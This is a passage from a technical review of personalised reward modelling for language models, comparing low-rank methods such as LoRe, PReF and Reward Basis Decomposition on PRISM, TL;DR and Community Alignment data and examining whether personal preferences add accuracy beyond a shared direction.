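Adaptation made two of the three mixtures worse. The newcomer bounds suggest that this can happen because estimating a user's coefficients from 50 comparisons adds error, while adaptation helps only if the shared components can represent how that user differs from others. In a separate test on another dataset, the experts in an ordinary mixture made strongly correlated predictions, so reweighting them can do little for an unusual user. The predictions of experts in a sparse mixture were almost uncorrelated.

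But the test leaves little room for personalisation to improve accuracy. Each pair consists of a user's highest- and lowest-ranked responses, and a single reward function that ignores the user already gets 92.4% right. The adapted sparse mixture beats the unadapted ordinary mixture by only 0.6 percentage points, or about six of the 1,000 test comparisons.

Wang and colleagues found much larger gains in a test where the target preferences differed more from the average and the system had to favour one attribute of a response, such as creativity or scientific rigour. The single reward function was right only 45% of the time. Fifty comparisons raised the sparse mixture's accuracy from 46% to 72% and the ordinary mixture's from 44% to 53%. Five comparisons raised the sparse mixture's accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

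The size of the advantage depended on the data used to train the experts. When the researchers trained them on comparisons from LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, both mixtures reached about 79%, and an ensemble of 20 reward models with adjustable weights reached 80%.

### How much sharing could have saved

U and the coefficients contain r(d + M) numbers in total, of which r² are redundant, so a rank-r model has r(d + M − r)/M free numbers per group when r is at most M and d. Comparing this with d shows how large a saving each design could have revealed.

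| Design | Groups | Features | Rank | Separate, per group | Joint, per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 24 | 24 | 3 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Kang, online | 10 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Kang, largest offline | 100 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 11.5 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, IMDb | 2 | 768 | 2 | 768 | 768 |
| Running example | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 7.5 |

Only the simulation by Zhong and colleagues combines a real restriction with a separate baseline, and it keeps the number of groups at 24. None of these experiments tests the theory's central prediction, that recruiting more groups lowers the number of comparisons each must supply until only the r coefficients are left to estimate. None of those that use comparison data gradually weakens one direction of the subspace or moves some groups out of it.

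A modest simulation could test the central prediction. With d = 200, r = 5 and n = 100 comparisons per group, the joint count falls from 24.5 numbers per group with 50 groups to 5.5 with 2,000. If parameter counting is right, the squared error should fall by a factor of about four and then level off as groups are added. Each group would supply half as many comparisons as there are features, which is below the minimum per-group sample in the theorem for joint estimation. The simulation would therefore also show whether the method needs that minimum or only the proof does.

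## Evidence from real annotators

Experiments with constructed groups cannot show whether people's preferences share a low-dimensional structure, or whether a developer could find that structure in the comparisons people actually supply. Three public datasets allow a more direct test because they record who made each comparison. Studies of these datasets have produced conflicting results on whether personalised reward functions predict people's choices better than a single merged one.

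### People, comparisons and features

PRISM holds feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that PRISM's design prevents overlap between users and prompts. No two people judge the same pair of responses, so nobody can directly measure how often they would disagree.

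The Reddit TL;DR dataset contains Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and identifies the worker who chose between them. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found 40 workers with at least 50 judgements each. These workers averaged about 4,000 judgements. Some pairs have judgements from several workers.

Community Alignment is a newer study of about 15,000 people in five countries. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 of the study's English-language users who had at least 50 usable pairs each. The median user in the sample supplied 225 pairs, of which about 135 were for training.

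The table gives the data each study used to learn the shared part of its model. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which is in the table, compared several personalised methods with merged ones.

| Data | People | Comparisons per person | Total | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Bose and colleagues) | 643 | 3.8 | 2,500 | 4,096, fixed |
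| PRISM (Rezk and colleagues) | 1,232 | 22 | 27,000 | retrained |
| TL;DR (Bose and colleagues) | 20 | 100 or 150 | 2,000 or 3,000 | 4,096, fixed |
| Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) | 200 | 135 | 27,000 | 4,096, fixed |

The theorem for joint estimation requires well over d comparisons from every group, and none of these samples has nearly that many. The Community Alignment users supplied about 3% of d, and the PRISM users in the first row supplied about 0.1%. The theorem also assumes fixed features, so it does not cover the experiments of Rezk and colleagues.

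The total number of comparisons is also small. A rank-8 model of 200 people with 4,096 features has about 34,000 free parameters, more than the 27,000 comparisons available to fit them. In both of Bose and colleagues' experiments with real annotators, the total is below 4,096, so even all the comparisons together could not determine one reward function without some further restriction on the weights. A method can in principle find a shared subspace from very few comparisons per group, but only with an enormous number of groups.

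### LoRe

LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) is joint estimation with one extra restriction. Bose and colleagues take 4,096 features from a frozen reward model and learn a linear map from these to r basic rewards. Each user's reward is a weighted average of the basic rewards, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Every user has equal influence on the fit, however many comparisons they supplied. For a new user, the method freezes the map and fits only the r weights.

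Bose and colleagues chose r from values between 2 and 50 by testing each on held-out data. They don't report which values they chose, so their results don't show how many directions are needed to represent human preferences.

The first test of LoRe used simulated users from PersonalLLM, again built by mixing its ten reward models. There were 1,000 users to learn from and another 1,000 to adapt to. In the most diverse population, nearly every user follows one of the ten models. In the most uniform one, users' preferences mix the models more. The table compares LoRe with a merged linear reward on the same features, giving accuracy first for known users and then for new ones.

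| Test | Comparisons per known / new user | Merged | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, most diverse | 45 / 9 | 86.3% / 86.4% | 94.3% / 93.3% |
| Simulated, most uniform | 45 / 9 | 93.2% / 93.1% | 96.0% / 96.1% |
| TL;DR | 100 / 50 | 60.0% / 60.0% | 65.0% / 66.2% |
| TL;DR | 150 / 50 | 63.2% / 64.3% | 66.2% / 66.7% |
| PRISM | 3.8 / 3.9 | 64.0% / 61.0% | 71.0% / 71.0% |

The simulated results look close to what the theory predicts. With rank 10 and 1,000 users, joint estimation has about 51 free parameters per user, close to the 45 comparisons each user supplied, while separate estimation would have 4,096. The task is also easier than a real one, because the pairs again compare a user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and the simulated user never makes a mistake.

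On TL;DR, LoRe's lead shrank as the data grew. With 100 comparisons from each known user, LoRe was 6.2 percentage points better for new users than the merged reward. With 150, it was 2.4 points better, mostly because the merged reward had improved. The standard deviation across random splits was about 1 point. Half of each worker's judgements, about 2,000 on average, were available for training, so Bose and colleagues could have tested whether the lead persists with more data. They also did not try giving every user the same weights after the fit, so part of the lead may come from a better estimate of what the workers have in common.

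LoRe's accuracy for new users rose steadily as each supplied more comparisons. Accuracy barely improved for two competing methods, PAL (the prototype method) and variational preference learning (VPL), which uses a neural network to turn a user's comparisons into a short description of their preferences.

The PRISM figures should be set aside because a data formatting error probably explains them. It would be surprising for fewer than four comparisons to make a new user exactly as predictable as a known one. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released data preparation code stores the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, which adds brackets and quotation marks to the rejected text. A reward model can then identify the chosen response from its formatting.

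With this error, Eldagla and colleagues got about 98% accuracy on held-out comparisons. After they corrected it, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. The published figure is 71%, so it is unclear how much the error changed it, but Bose and colleagues indicated in private correspondence that the error had affected their numbers. Rezk and colleagues also report that the released code does not reproduce the PRISM result.

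### Reward factorization

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same linear structure but allow negative coefficients. Their method, PReF, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, whose entries record who preferred what. It then works as follows:

1. A singular value decomposition of the table gives rough values for the users' coefficients and for each pair's differences on r base reward functions.
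2. A neural network learns to reproduce those differences from the text of the responses.
3. Further training adjusts the network and the coefficients together to make the recorded choices most probable, with a penalty on large coefficients.
4. For a new user, the network stays fixed. The system chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about the user's coefficients, and refits them by logistic regression after each answer.

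The starting values matter because the joint fit is non-convex. Without them, results varied much more between training runs. Fifteen chosen questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

The decomposition needs pairs that many users have judged, which PRISM does not provide. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore kept PRISM's prompts and participant descriptions, but used a language model to simulate the participants' choices. They generated about 110,000 judgements, with 50 simulated users judging each pair. In a second dataset, Attributes, they simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise or humorous responses.

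The experiments used six base functions for the PRISM-based data and eight for Attributes. On the PRISM-based data, with 40 answers from each new user, using more than six functions barely improved predictions. The singular values of the table of choices also levelled off at about six. Since a language model made the choices, these results are evidence about the rank of its role-play, not of the participants' own preferences.

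PReF needed about five answers from a new simulated user to predict the user's preferences better than a merged reward model. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. On Attributes, a second language model compared the responses PReF selected with unpersonalised ones. It preferred PReF's responses 77% of the time after five answers from the user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. VPL started at 78% and stopped improving at 80%.

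Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a study with 28 volunteers, who were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's coefficients on base functions learned from the simulated Attributes users. Each of the other 15 pairs contained a GPT-4o response and a revision of it, picked from a pool to suit the volunteer. Volunteers chose the personalised revision 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

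This is the only test described here in which people judged responses made for them. But it has no control in which volunteers saw revisions chosen for somebody else. If people generally prefer the revised responses, the personalised ones would win even if the coefficients were meaningless. Some volunteers almost always chose the personalised response and others were close to indifferent, which is consistent with either effective personalisation or a general preference for revised responses.

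### Separating what people share from what divides them

The missing control matters because a personalised model can beat a merged one without having learned anything about individuals. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate the two effects. In the notation used here, they write person m's reward weights as

θₘ = U(ᾱ + δₘ),

where ᾱ is common to everyone and δₘ is that person's deviation. The vector Uᾱ is the shared direction. After fitting the whole model, they set every δₘ to zero and measure how much accuracy falls. The coefficients can be negative, so two people with opposite tastes can share one column of U. LoRe's non-negative weights need two columns for that.

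On Community Alignment, the pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition did 3.0 points better at every rank tested, from 1 to 20. Setting all deviations from the shared direction to zero changed its accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the shared direction accounts for the whole improvement. The corrected version of LoRe did 3.2 points worse than the pretrained model at ranks of 5 and above. It overfit, predicting 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of new ones.

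Eldagla and colleagues also tested adaptation to 60 new users with the shared part frozen.

| Comparisons from the new user | Shared direction only | With personal coefficients | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

The shared direction worked well for people whose data was not used to fit it, and fitting personal coefficients never helped. The losses from fitting them at five and ten comparisons are about the size of their standard deviations, but they are what we would expect from the newcomer bounds when coefficient error outweighs any real difference between people.

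*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorization methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and without a measure of uncertainty. Borrowing information from other users and accounting for uncertainty should reduce the error that comes from having only a few noisy comparisons. But if the shared basis contains no direction on which people reliably differ, the best such a method can do is estimate the population average for everyone.

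The results on PRISM were similar. The shared direction predicted 63.3% of held-out choices, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained model, and a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

To describe the shared direction, Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for 11 named concepts. They obtained each concept direction from pairs of responses that a language model wrote to differ in that quality. In Community Alignment, the shared direction favoured confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, even after they removed the part it shared with the pretrained model. Response length hardly predicted choices.

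These labels are tentative. The cosines between the shared direction and the concepts were all below 0.08, and the concept directions depended on which language model wrote the text. With text from another model, the link with diversity could no longer be distinguished from chance. Eldagla and colleagues could not name any components that divide people, because the deviations fitted to real data contained no reproducible signal. Each person's direction was nearly the same as the shared one.

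Finding no differences could mean that the method failed to detect them, so they also tested it on 60 artificial users with opposing tastes. For these users, one global direction predicted 52% of choices correctly, while a user's own fitted direction predicted 91%. Reward Basis Decomposition recovered most of this structure even at rank 1, with 89% accuracy.

Eldagla and colleagues then planted two groups with opposite preferences in PRISM's own feature vectors. Fifteen comparisons per person were enough to raise accuracy from 54% to 83%. But the planted signal was very strong, since its size in each pair was half the typical length of the whole feature difference. If ordinary differences were spread evenly over 4,096 features, any one direction would hold about 1/64 of that length, so the planted signal was roughly 32 times as large as a typical one. The test rules out an obvious split into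 two camps but not subtler differences, as they acknowledge.

### Studies where one reward function does as well

Rezk and colleagues reached a similar result with different models. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the original PRISM choices with each of several personalised methods. They adapted the resulting reward models to 139 new users, who each supplied about 14.5 comparisons, split between adaptation and testing. The main results use one test comparison per user to save computation, and an appendix gives the results for all the test comparisons.

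| Reward model | One test comparison per person | All test comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, reward read from the last token | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| LoRe, alternating updates | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| Merged, reward averaged over tokens | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Separate small network per user | 52.8% | 49.7% |

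The right-hand column is the better guide. With 139 comparisons, sampling error is nearly 4 points. The merged model's 13-point drop is too large for sampling error to explain, so the single comparisons were probably easier than the rest.

On the full test set, the merged model leads PReF and PAL by about 2 points, while the two merged models differ by more than 5. How the reward was read from the network therefore mattered more than the choice between a merged reward and the best personalised ones. Rezk and colleagues had to change PReF to score single responses, and they ran it without the dense table of overlapping judgements it was designed for. They used 8 latent dimensions for PReF, PAL and LoRe and 20 for the alternating version of LoRe, so the comparison does not test whether a different number of dimensions would have done better.

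Their results on TL;DR were the opposite. For new users with 100 comparisons each, PAL correctly predicted 87.0% of choices and LoRe 82.6%, against 73.7% for the merged model. But Rezk and colleagues describe this version of the data as having binary stylistic preferences, and 87% is far above the 67% that Bose and colleagues achieved on the workers' choices. The labels very probably follow a simple rule, such as a preference for short or long summaries. If so, this result should be grouped with those from simulated users.

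Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. The methods included separate reward models, one merged model and several ways of conditioning a shared model on the user's identity. Only the TL;DR dataset involved real annotators, and they used the five who had contributed most. The other two datasets contain simulated users, with deliberately opposed tastes in one and built from eight existing reward models in the other. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so their methods do not estimate a shared subspace on fixed features.

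With the opposed simulated users, the methods differed by up to 36%. The best method learned a description of each user and also trained on what all users had in common. It beat separate models by up to 6%. On TL;DR, all methods but one performed about equally well. The exception, which prompted the language model with a few of the user's past choices to predict the next one, did little better than guessing.

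That failure reflects the limits of Llama 2 more than those of the approach. Rezk and colleagues found that showing a newer 7-billion-parameter model relevant examples from the user worked better than any of the personalised reward models for writing titles in a researcher's style.

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning an existing reward model to individual simulated users also reduced its accuracy on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. Fine-tuning to the TL;DR annotators caused almost no such loss, presumably because their preferences hardly differed from the average.

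Neither study measured a loss for a real minority. Dong and colleagues count someone as a minority user if they agree with the majority vote less than half the time. The five TL;DR annotators agreed with it between 81% and 87% of the time, so none was a minority user. The only minority user was simulated and agreed with the majority 33% of the time. The merged model failed to capture this user's preferences, a separate model captured them, and the best shared method captured them only partly. Rezk and colleagues report averages over users and don't break them down by how unusual each person's choices were.

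### Disagreement is not always a difference in taste

The gains may be small because annotators mostly want the same thing. People with identical tastes also disagree when two responses are nearly tied, so the disagreement in the TL;DR data doesn't rule this out. There, the five annotators were not unanimous on 49% of pairs, and at least two of them dissented on 27%.

Suppose that all five annotators have the same reward function, and that it rates the two summaries as equally good in 43% of pairs. They choose at random on those pairs, and on the rest each departs from the common preference 3% of the time. If all five judge every pair, they disagree on about 48% of pairs, and at least two dissent from the majority on 27%, very close to the real figures. Each annotator would agree with the majority about 85% of the time, which is within the range that Dong and colleagues found.

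This shows that counts of disagreement can't distinguish a difference in taste from a near-tie, though it doesn't prove that the annotators had identical tastes. To separate differences in taste from near-ties, a study would have to ask the same person about the same pair more than once. Someone with a firm but unusual preference would repeat their choice, while someone facing a near-tie would often change it. Dong and colleagues note that they could not measure this consistency for TL;DR.

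### How small a difference could the data reveal?

The other obvious explanation is that each person supplied too few comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues checked this in their most productive users and found no benefit from personal coefficients among the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or among the 37 with at least 250. But the fit uses everyone's data to find the directions on which people differ, so extra comparisons from a few people do little to help it find them.

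The random-matrix approximation behind the earlier calculation of fitted spectra gives a rough limit. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, a direction leaves almost no usable trace in the joint fit if its strength is below about

(4/n) × √(d/M).

With n = 135, M = 200 and d = 4,096, the limit is 0.13. On this scale, reward weights of length 1 predict about 67% of choices, which is also the accuracy of the shared direction on Community Alignment. A dividing direction of strength 0.13 would add about 1 percentage point to average accuracy if the developer knew it exactly. The measured effect of the deviations was −0.07 points, which shows that the fit did not find a difference of that size but doesn't rule out a real one.

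The limit is more serious for a minority. If a fraction of the population has an extra taste with weights of length 1 and nobody else cares about it, the strength of that direction equals the fraction, so the fit could miss a minority smaller than about 13%. With 15 comparisons from each of 1,029 PRISM users, the limit rises to 0.53, and the fit could miss a taste held by half the population.

These numbers are approximate because the feature vectors of real language models vary much more in some directions than in others, and a difference in a high-variance direction would be easier to find. A strong division across the whole Community Alignment sample should still have been at least partly visible, so large and common differences are unlikely unless the features fail to represent them.

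### Rank, features and the measure of success

The Community Alignment results make a wrong rank an unlikely explanation. Accuracy was the same from rank 1 to rank 20, and the shared direction accounted for all of the improvement at every rank. If the rank had been too low to represent people's differences, raising it should have helped. The evidence is weaker for PRISM because Rezk and colleagues did not vary the rank systematically.

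Weak features are much harder to rule out. Eldagla and colleagues took their features from a reward model trained to score each response the same way for everyone, and Barreto and colleagues' experiments with artificial raters suggested that such training can remove what distinguishes people. The planted tastes can't test for this, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them using those same features, so the features were certain to capture them. Rezk and colleagues did retrain part of the network and still found the merged model best on PRISM, but their network was small and had only 27,000 comparisons to learn from. A better test would fit both kinds of reward model to the same people's choices using several sets of features, including some learned with annotator identities.

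Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because developers want better responses. Rezk and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well it steered a language model. They added the reward to the language model's score for each possible next word, a method called reward-guided decoding. Across methods, the rank correlation between accuracy before and after this step was 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only about eight methods.

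Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark called Pref-LaMP to test the responses themselves, using researchers' abstracts and the titles they had given them. At the largest model size, LoRe's reward model picked the right title 66% of the time and the merged one 85%. But when either one guided a language model, the titles it produced overlapped almost equally with the real ones (scores of 45.97 and 45.96). The score was 45.46 with no reward and 48.90 with examples from the same researcher in the prompt.

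The benchmark is an odd test of personal taste because each rejected title belongs to a different abstract. A model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without knowing the author. That favours a merged reward in the accuracy test, but it doesn't explain why such different reward models led to nearly identical titles. Reward-guided decoding apparently made little use of their differences.

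The weak link between accuracy and response quality may depend on the test. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on its own set of personal comparisons track the quality of the resulting policies much better than scores on other benchmarks do, both for choosing the best of several responses and for reinforcement learning. So accuracy may still be informative in general, even though it failed to predict response quality on one benchmark with one decoding method. This doesn't change the null results on Pref-LaMP, where personalised rewards did not produce better titles than the merged reward.

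The existing studies can therefore distinguish a shared improvement from a personal one, and can largely rule out a wrong rank on Community Alignment. They don't yet show whether the personal differences are small, the data are too few, or the features omit those differences. Community Alignment already has 941 English-language users with at least 100 pairs each, and Eldagla and colleagues fitted all of them when they studied the shared direction. Measuring the personal contribution on all 941, with the same number of comparisons per person, would roughly halve the detection limit, to 0.06. Repeated judgements of the same pairs would still have to be collected.
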